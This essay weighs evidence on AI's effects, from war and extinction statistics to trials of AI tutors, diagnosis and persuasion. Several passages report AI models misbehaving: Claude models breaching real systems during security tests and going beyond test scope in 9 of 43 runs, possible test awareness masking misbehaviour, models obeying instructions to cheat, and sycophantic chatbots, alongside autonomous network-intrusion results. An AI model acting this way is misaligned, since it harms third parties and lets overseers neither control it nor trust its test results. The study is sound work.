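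Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, make this criticism of Pinker using data on 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Wars that killed at least five million came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied widely, so several decades without one are poor evidence that such wars have become less likely. They conclude that the data do not show whether the danger has fallen. They also estimate that the true average size of a large conflict is about twice the average in the record, because the worst possible wars have not happened.

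The result also depends on whether one counts total deaths or deaths as a share of world population. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people, and the Second World War about 73 million. Scaled to the world population of 2015, those tolls become about 390 million and 230 million. Pinker prefers the scaled figures because they show how much danger an average person faced. His critics reply that a million deaths are no less terrible because more people are alive elsewhere. Scaling also magnifies any errors in the oldest numbers, and Cirillo and Taleb say the An Lushan toll could be ten times too high.

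Clauset tested whether the long peace since 1945 could be luck. Of the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, he classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, about one every six years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, about one every thirteen. He then simulated other histories by keeping the year in which each war began and drawing its size at random from the record. Although large wars never became less likely in these simulations, 62% of the simulations contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He estimated that the peace would have to last about another hundred years to become statistically significant.

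The 62% figure covers a peaceful period anywhere in the 181 years. That is a fair test if people picked out the years after 1945 only because they were peaceful. But nuclear weapons and the United Nations gave people a separate reason to expect a change then. At the average rate for the whole record, about 8.5 large wars would begin in any particular 64-year period. If wars began at random, there would be about a 15% chance of five or fewer, so luck is still a reasonable explanation on this test, but a weaker one than on the first.

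Studies using other methods have found more change. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) estimated the dates of change from the data and found that the pattern of war deaths shifted around 1910 and again around 1950. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) examined 570 wars between 1816 and 2007, including civil wars. He found no convincing decline in the number of battle deaths, but a likely decline relative to world population from 1947 onwards.

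An average person has therefore probably run less risk of dying in battle since the late 1940s, but nobody can yet tell whether a very large war has become less likely. Clauset's model, which assumes that nothing has changed, gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) found that fighting in the conflicts they studied was about as likely to become ten times deadlier from one year to the next as ten times less deadly. Civil wars tended to calm down once they became very large, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating, so the long peace may be partly due to small wars happening not to grow.

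If the danger of a large war has stayed the same, the reason may be that states still have no authority above them that can reliably settle their disputes. This could keep the danger constant even if human nature changed.

### Longer lives

Life expectancy is much clearer evidence of improvement. It has risen from roughly 30 years in pre-agricultural societies to over 70 worldwide, according to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026), an otherwise pessimistic paper.

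Much of the gain in life expectancy came from saving children's lives, which raises the average sharply. Suppose 40% of children die at two and everyone else dies at 60. Life expectancy is then about 37. If only 4% of children die at two, it rises to about 58, although adults live no longer. Clean water, vaccines and better food brought most of the improvement.

This is good evidence that technology can improve life without improving people, but poor evidence about survival, because demographers calculate life expectancy from the death rates of a particular year, which leave out disasters that have not happened. Measured life expectancy could be high even in a world with a 1% chance each year of a war that would kill everyone.

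### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the age of the human species to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. They assume that the yearly risk has stayed constant. If it were high, humanity would be very unlikely to have survived this long, so its survival is evidence against a high risk.

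| Record of survival | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving that long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in a million |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 10 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 10 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the last. The last figure is less certain because it treats the survival of the whole genus as a guide to the survival of one species, and the Neanderthals and several other human species died out. But the known natural dangers are also rare. For example, asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years.

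If the natural extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, an AI that removed every natural threat for the next 1,000 years would raise humanity's chance of surviving them by at most about 0.115 percentage points. A 1% risk of extinction from introducing the AI would be almost nine times as large as that benefit. Defences against natural disease could still save millions of lives, but the argument that AI will save the species has to rest mainly on dangers that people have created.

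The estimate does not cover those dangers, because early humans did not face them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, a one-in-three chance of war implies a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction for that year. That is more than four times their most cautious limit on the natural risk and about 290 times their lowest.

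### Near misses and survivorship bias

During the same crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to use the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more, and he reported a false alarm.

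Nielsen credits each man with stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange. That may be too strong, since other people would still have had to decide to launch, but it is worrying that so much depended on who was on duty. Clauset thinks individuals shape particular events in the history of war but have less effect on its long-run pattern (University of Colorado Boulder, 2018). A full nuclear war could be an exception, because that one event might end the pattern.

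No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the chance of nuclear war were 3.6% a year, 81 years without one would still happen about one time in twenty. At that rate, a nuclear war within the next century would be almost certain. The record therefore rules out only very high yearly risks of nuclear war, whereas 200,000 years of human survival rule out even fairly low yearly risks of extinction.

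*Survivorship bias* is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough for someone to examine them. Nobody can look back on a history in which everyone died, so the historical record might show no human extinction even if survival had been very unlikely.

To examine how far this could distort their estimate, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that humans had to reach some further stage, such as writing or science, before they could study their own past. If the chance of reaching that stage was small and constant over time, the limits on natural risk change by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, most species that reached the stage would have done so early, before something killed them, so their past would be short, unlike humanity's.

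Human development doesn't seem to follow a fixed timetable, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became common in Europe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it implausible that the stage always takes nearly 200,000 years. If it did, every species that studied its past would find a long record, so ours would be almost worthless as evidence.

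The bias also matters less for nuclear war than people might expect. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors who could record them, so the absence of one since 1945 is real evidence about the risk, though the period is short. But nobody could look back on a superintelligence takeover that killed everyone, so human survival to date provides little evidence about that danger.

### Whether intelligence itself is the danger

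Klotz argues from the history of life on Earth that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years, and cyanobacteria, among the simplest living things, at least 2.7 billion. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself. Intelligence did not protect animals from mass extinctions, and small bodies and a varied diet helped more when an asteroid killed the large dinosaurs.

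He thinks this danger comes from the power to change the world faster than one can predict the results. Even a perfectly aligned AI would have that power, and so would kinder people. If he is right, neither alignment nor moral enhancement would be enough to make humanity safe.

The general point about power is plausible, but the evolutionary evidence adds little to it. Only one species has built a technological civilisation, and it has not died out, so nobody can work out how often such species destroy themselves. Klotz concedes that 300,000 years is too short for a verdict, and that comparing humans with ancient survivors leaves out the simple creatures that disappeared. He also compares one young species with large groups of related species, and a group tends to outlast most of its member species.

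Species without human-like intelligence have also transformed the world dangerously. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life then on Earth. They could not have foreseen this or changed course, whereas people can sometimes foresee the dangers they create and avoid them. Klotz accepts this as the best objection to his argument, but replies that people have so far created such dangers faster than they have learned to control them. Someone who thinks humanity is in a time of perils could agree with him about the past and still expect control to catch up.

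### Institutions that worked

People have learned to control some dangers. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and the last natural case was in 1977. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign against it during the Cold War. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, and production of the banned chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

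Nuclear weapons have also spread more slowly than Kennedy feared. In 1963 he thought that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, but only nine have them today. Treaties, inspections, allies' promises of protection and the difficulty of making the nuclear material all helped. Nielsen gives some of the credit to the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the American bomb project once it was clear that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb. Rotblat later led the Pugwash conferences, which contributed to nuclear treaties.

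None of these successes required people to become less selfish or less suspicious of their rivals. But these are selected examples. Governments have known about climate change for decades without stopping it, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty banning such weapons.

Nielsen's account of safety helps explain the difference. Airline passengers notice when something goes wrong, which gives airlines a commercial reason to prevent it, and deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years. Markets did much worse with asbestos, whose harm took decades to appear, and with air pollution, which harms strangers. In such cases, someone has to organise protection in another way.

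AI resembles both kinds of case. A chatbot that insults customers is like a faulty aircraft, and its maker will want to fix it quickly. A model that helps a stranger design a virus a year after its release is more like pollution, because the company may lose nothing. The nuclear precedent suggests controlling whatever is scarce. Training the most capable models requires huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make, so governments could perhaps monitor those chips as they monitor nuclear material. But once a developer releases a model for download, anyone can copy it, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

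AI may also leave less time to respond than earlier dangers did. Chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, 13 years before the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came 23 years after Hiroshima. If Amodei is right that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, institutions this slow will act too late. The precedents are much more encouraging if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to change society.

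The precedents are least useful if the AI itself is trying to avoid control. Smallpox and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer could not learn about plans to stop them or act differently under inspection.

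## Experiments on how AI affects people

Experiments can test on a small scale how different tools change what people do, though nobody can rerun the twentieth century to test this. If researchers randomly assign who uses an AI system, the people with and without it will have similar motives on average, so a large difference in what they do afterwards probably comes from the system.

### AI tutors

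Human tutoring is one of the most effective ways to teach a struggling student. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) put its average effect at about 0.3 standard deviations and the cost of intensive programmes at several thousand dollars per student a year. The AI tutor they tested cost about $15, so it would be valuable even if it were only half as effective.

The most encouraging of three large trials reported in 2026 took place in Sierra Leone. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), researchers randomly chose half of 48 mathematics classes (1,763 students in all) to use the company's Gemini chatbot in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals, students worked in pairs on the chatbot's questions, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the other classes, enough to move a student from the 50th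 percentile to the 60th. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

Stronger students gained more. If the trend Google reports is linear, students who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and those who started one below gained about 0.06. The trial also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot rather than from the tablets, pair work and newly planned lessons that came with it.

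Oreopoulos and Low ran a much longer trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. For two years, randomly chosen year groups used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without the AI, based on other research. Nearly every student tried the tutor, but the typical student wrote to it in 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

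The third trial seems to show harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland, where 15 of 30 instructors added an AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. Between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant, and recorded participation in online activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the evidence for this difference was weaker.

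But Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and that only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students rather than give them answers. If these users accounted for the whole average loss of 0.29 standard deviations, they would have lost nearly two standard deviations on average, enough to drop a student from the middle of the class to about the third percentile. An effect that large is very hard to believe, since many of them opened the assistant only once.

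*Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, the University of Maryland's own summary, reports that the results held even for students who never used the assistant. Perhaps instructors who had the assistant gave less help themselves. The results could also be due to chance. Instructors set the grades and the online activities, and with only 15 instructors in each group, one group could have happened to include more strict graders. The trial is a good reason not to expect benefits from merely turning on a chatbot, but it is weak evidence that talking to one makes students worse at their subject.

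In a fourth trial, from November, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, such as coaches that ask questions and simulated clients for students to interview. Some classes started using the tools at once and others a term later, and the researchers compared how much each class's results had changed from earlier years. The study covered 7,200 students, and scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own students. That is plausible, but no group used a centrally designed tool, so the trial shows that the tools worked but not whether having instructors design them was the reason.

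An earlier experiment with high-school students, which Oreopoulos and Low summarise, better isolates the effect of design. Bastani and colleagues gave some students unrestricted access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and others a version that would only guide them. Students with unrestricted access solved more practice problems but did worse than other students on a later exam without AI. The guided version avoided this harm. The ordinary wish to finish homework quickly led students with unrestricted access to copy answers, while those with the guided version had to do some of the thinking to finish.

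AI can teach people who work with it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring on material for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Getting students to do that work is harder. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), which reports a companion experiment to the Tennessee trial, found the most promising results on a delayed test when students had to master one exercise before moving on and the AI was part of that routine. These results favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view that even a technology that already works brings benefits only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it.

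### Diagnosis

AI may already be better than many doctors at diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, of a system called MAI-DxO. In this system, several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, choose questions and tests, and challenge one another before settling on an answer. The system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

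The journalist Park (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials got 22% of them right. The system also ordered cheaper tests. But the physicians were generalists, and a hospital would normally send patients like these to specialists or a team, who would have been a more demanding comparison.

All the cases were simulated. The system and the physicians received information about a patient by asking for it, so neither had to notice a limp or work out that a patient was lying about his drinking. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged to study real patients at a Boston hospital.

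The hard cases may also overstate the accuracy of a system that readily suggests rare diseases, because journals publish unusual cases. If five of 1,000 people with the same bad headache had a rare disease, a system that detected 83% of such cases would find about four of them. If it also wrongly suggested the disease in 2% of the others, it would alarm about 20 people who didn't have it, and only one warning in six would be right. The emergency cases are therefore better evidence about ordinary medicine, although the gap there is smaller. A gap of 33 percentage points would still matter a great deal if even a third of it remained in real wards.

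### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a simple game to test whether people behave well with AI, which is a separate question from whether they learn or recover. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The true total was 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

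The 597 participants in the first study were randomly assigned either to report the rolls themselves or to tell a machine how to report them.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| They reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for what the machine should report for each number | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
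| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same figures for those who did.

Each step down the table makes it easier to cheat without saying so. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" knows it is a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can get false reports from the machine without spelling them out. Part of the fall may come from how the researchers counted. They classed every setting short of full accuracy as at least partly dishonest, while a participant may have thought that one notch towards profit was harmless. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues measured the reported totals instead.

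In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human helper and some for an AI model. In the die game, they were not significantly more likely to ask an AI model to cheat than to ask a human. But human helpers obeyed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while AI models obeyed about 60% to 95%. The 60% figure comes from a tax game in which cheating took money from the Red Cross.

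A dishonest employer has always needed employees who would go along with him, and their scruples have protected other people. An AI helper without such scruples removes that protection, even if the employer is no worse than before. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about soldiers who would not break a strike, though the stakes here are only a few cents.

Engineers can restore some of the protection. General reminders that dishonesty is wrong had little effect on most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best, but a developer would have to write a separate ban for every kind of fraud. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. The effect of the dial doesn't depend on how advanced the AI is, because the program behind it was very simple.

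Delegation can also make people more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, an experiment from 2022, used a game in which members of a group pay into a common fund and risk losing what they kept if the fund falls short. People contributed more when they handed the decisions to artificial agents. One likely reason is that they had to choose a policy before other players' low contributions could provoke them. Delegation may therefore improve conduct when a machine carries out a commitment someone has made, but worsen it when the machine is given only a vague goal of making a profit.

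### Flattery and quarrels

Many people now ask chatbots about their relationships. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by comparing the responses of 11 leading models with those of humans. The models told people they had acted well 49% more often than humans did. When readers of an online forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

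The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot. Some talked to a flattering version and others to a version that was readier to disagree. After one conversation, people who had talked to the flattering version felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in related experiments with 1,605 people and imagined quarrels. These results did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, or on whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it.

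Both groups in the live experiment talked to a chatbot, so the gap between them may come partly from the flattering version making people stubborn and partly from the franker one making them humble. Either way, the developer's choice affected how people intended to treat someone they knew. Cheng and colleagues measured only intentions, not whether people went on to apologise.

People trusted the flattering version more and were more eager to use it again. This is a problem for Andreessen's faith in markets. His butcher loses customers when he sells bad meat, but a company whose chatbot flatters people may gain customers. The friend who never gets an apology isn't a customer, so he can't take his business elsewhere. Companies could make people less considerate by selling them what they like to hear, even if no executive wants that.

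### Agreement and persuasion

AI can also help people who disagree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, about a system they called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question.
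2. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them.
3. The system showed the group the statement that the predicted rankings favoured.
4. Members criticised it, and the system produced a revised version.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The successful statements included minority criticisms as well as the majority's views.

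A preference of 56 to 44 is modest. The system did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Its aim was also unusually benign, but somebody else who controlled the drafting could offer the group only statements that suited a government, and members might still feel that they had reached agreement by themselves.

Such a person could probably influence many people, since earlier research that Cheng and colleagues cite found that AI can be highly persuasive. Much the same skill could promote vaccination, which would support the optimistic thesis, or a fraud, which would count against it. If one company's chatbot reached most voters and shifted the vote by just one percentage point, it could decide a very close referendum.

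### Constant motives in changed conditions

These experiments are the most direct evidence about what follows from the fixed-nature claim. Nobody's character had time to change between reading the instructions and turning the dial, yet honesty was 80 percentage points lower among people with the dial than among those who reported for themselves. Similarly, the same kinds of people, with the same kinds of quarrels, used the flattering and frank chatbots. A defender of the fixed-nature claim can accept these results, since people's desire for money and a good opinion of themselves explains them well. But how honest or forgiving people will be once AI is widespread depends heavily on what engineers build.

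AI can make people better or worse, so using less of it is not the only way to prevent harm. Companies can build tutors that guide students, systems that refuse to falsify reports, and chatbots willing to tell a user "you were unfair to her." Whether they will is less certain, and people's preference for flattery suggests that some companies will need pressure from regulators or from customers who care about more than comfort.

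The size of the effects outside the laboratory is uncertain. Most participants in the experiments on honesty and flattery were Americans, and people elsewhere may find different things unfair or shameful, as the ultimatum game showed. The stakes were also small. A person who would be slightly dishonest for 25 cents might refuse when the sum is large enough to ruin somebody, or might find the larger sum more tempting.

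Short experiments are also a poor guide to long-term effects. Eight weeks of AI lessons in Sierra Leone added 0.26 standard deviations, but gains must slow at some point, because at that pace a 36-week school year would add about 1.2 and ten years nearly 12. Harm may not build up steadily either. If every flattering conversation cut people's willingness to apologise by another 10%, only 12% of it would be left after twenty, but it is just as likely that people get used to flattery and start to discount it. Even the two-year trial in Tennessee is little help in judging which of these effects last.

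A trial also changes life for its participants but not for the rest of society. One student with a good tutor may get into a better university. If every applicant had the same tutor, they would all know more mathematics, but the number of places would stay the same, so part of the individual benefit would cancel out. Harms can also cancel out, or they can spread. A few people who use machines to cheat on their taxes are a nuisance to the tax office, but if most people did it, the country might stop trusting tax returns altogether, and honest people would have less reason to stay honest.

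The longest-lasting effects of AI may come from growing up with it, and no experiment has measured them. An adult who uses a flattering chatbot has already spent decades learning from friends who sulked, argued and forgave. A child who was five when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 will turn forty in 2057, and researchers could not see how she treats her own teenage children until around then.

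## Evidence from AI systems in testing and use

Trials with pupils and patients measure how people respond to AI, but not how the systems behave when they act alone or whether a whole society can keep up with them. By the end of 2026, computer security, science, a war and the AI companies' own tests had provided evidence on both points. In security, science and war, people and organisations were often the slowest or weakest part. The companies' tests point to a problem that better organisations alone could not solve.

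### Finding flaws and fixing them

Computer security is the best current test of whether AI will protect people from other AI. Attackers and defenders can use similar models, an attack clearly works or fails, and defenders can send a fix to millions of machines overnight. Nobody can update millions of immune systems overnight, so if AI does not help defenders in computer security, it will probably help them even less against an engineered virus.

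AI is already very good at finding software flaws, but repairs have come much more slowly. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find weaknesses in their software before attackers did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which went through Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been sent to the people who maintain the software, so only about 4% of these flaws were marked as fixed.

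That figure may be too pessimistic, because many of the reports may have been recent and some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. But we would expect a backlog when AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them. Suppose a small team receives ten reports a month and fixes all ten. If AI then finds a hundred flaws a month and makes the team three times as fast, 70 go unfixed every month, and after a year the backlog is 840.

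Those flaws existed before AI found them, so finding them does no harm in itself, but an attacker's AI could find them too. Defenders may still gain more in the long run, because developers, unlike attackers, can search a program for flaws before its release. For now, safety depends on how quickly maintainers, many of them volunteers, can check a repair and how quickly everyone else installs it. AI can write repairs, but somebody has to make sure an update to a hospital's computers doesn't stop its scanners from working.

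Governments are trying to speed up this work. A British government case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, describes how a unit that coordinates cyber defence across the public sector is exploring safe ways to use the most advanced models.

### An attack without human help

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. The testers had planted a weak path in earlier test networks for the models to find, but they planted none in this one. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

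Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the test network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The institute that ran the test had not seen this on its test networks before, and its chief executive said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

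Twelve successes in a row do not prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would do this about one time in twenty. The conditions also favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. A real team might notice an intruder within 15 hours. The test therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

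These tests show how fast the danger from AI cyberattacks is growing. In April, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. About seven months later, a model succeeded every time against a much harder target. Few organisations can rebuild their defences in seven months. At $168 an attempt, the cost would deter few attackers, so much depends on the models' safeguards, which offer no protection if a developer releases a similar model for download without them.

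### Proofs and experiments

AI's recent results in mathematics are the clearest evidence that it can add to human knowledge. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The result implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in the field. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

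These proofs answer the old objection that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out. They also show what AI can do with almost none of the waiting that limits how far it can speed up medicine. A mathematician doesn't need to grow cells or recruit patients, and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step.

Human understanding remains slow, and a correct proof can do little for people until somebody understands it well enough to use it. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They now limit each author to five submissions and require a video in which an author explains the work. Even so, the public list had reached 1,665 submissions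 by November, about twice the usual number.

Most sciences have to wait for experiments. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

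Someone who works 45 hours a week and saves seven can do the old work in 38, so they can get about 18% more done. That is valuable, but far less than the tenfold acceleration Amodei expects in biology. The comparison is a little unfair, because he was writing about much more capable systems than many of these scientists use, and because hours saved don't measure research that nobody could have done without AI. The scientists also estimated their own savings, and Google, which sells AI, helped run the survey.

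A growing backlog may just mean that scientists have more good ideas, but it fits Amodei's list of limiting factors, only some of which are human. Universities can hire more technicians and ethics committees can meet more often, but neither change would shorten the time a mouse takes to age.

### The school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran provides grimmer evidence about how people use AI. On the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. A separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died.

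The cause is less certain, because most of what is known comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists about an internal Pentagon inquiry. They told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, then included the school among its recommended targets, and some staff at US Central Command trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

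There was public evidence that the record was outdated. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report citing American media, says that satellite images on public sale from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

The main dispute is over who should have caught the error. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir has said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, those staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

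Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final call, but he was giving his own assessment. The Pentagon began an investigation in March. It had published no findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon put off a related review.

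Having a human make the final decision protects people only if that person has the time and information to say no. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One officer reviewing them all in turn would have had less than 90 seconds for each. In practice, many people share such work and can do some of it in advance. But when software produces targets faster, an army needs more reviewers to keep the same standard of care.

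Armies made this kind of mistake before they had AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the American government blamed outdated maps. Nothing officials have described about the Minab strike suggests that Maven pursued a goal of its own, and even a perfectly aligned system could recommend a school as a target if its data listed the school as a base. AI might also have prevented the strike if someone had used it to compare the old records with recent satellite images. Connecting two databases and keeping enough specialists would probably have done more to protect the children than any improvement in the model.

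### Misconduct during tests

Better organisation would have solved only part of the problem in several 2026 incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four of them. Each happened during a security exercise that an outside partner had built. The partner told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and the model gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

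Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, so the incidents were rare. A human mistake also made them possible, and a model that believes it is in a simulation may have no reason to think it is harming anyone.

That excuse is weaker in a fifth case, in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model's cyber safeguards were off, as they were in the four earlier incidents.

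Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault bears directly on Thorstad's doubt that an AI would care so little about people that it would disempower them. Nine runs in 43 are good evidence that a current model sometimes shows too little concern, though the harm was tiny compared with disempowerment and the testers set the goal.

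Newer models have behaved better, which is reassuring only if better training is the reason. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the models improved because of their training or because they are more aware of being tested.

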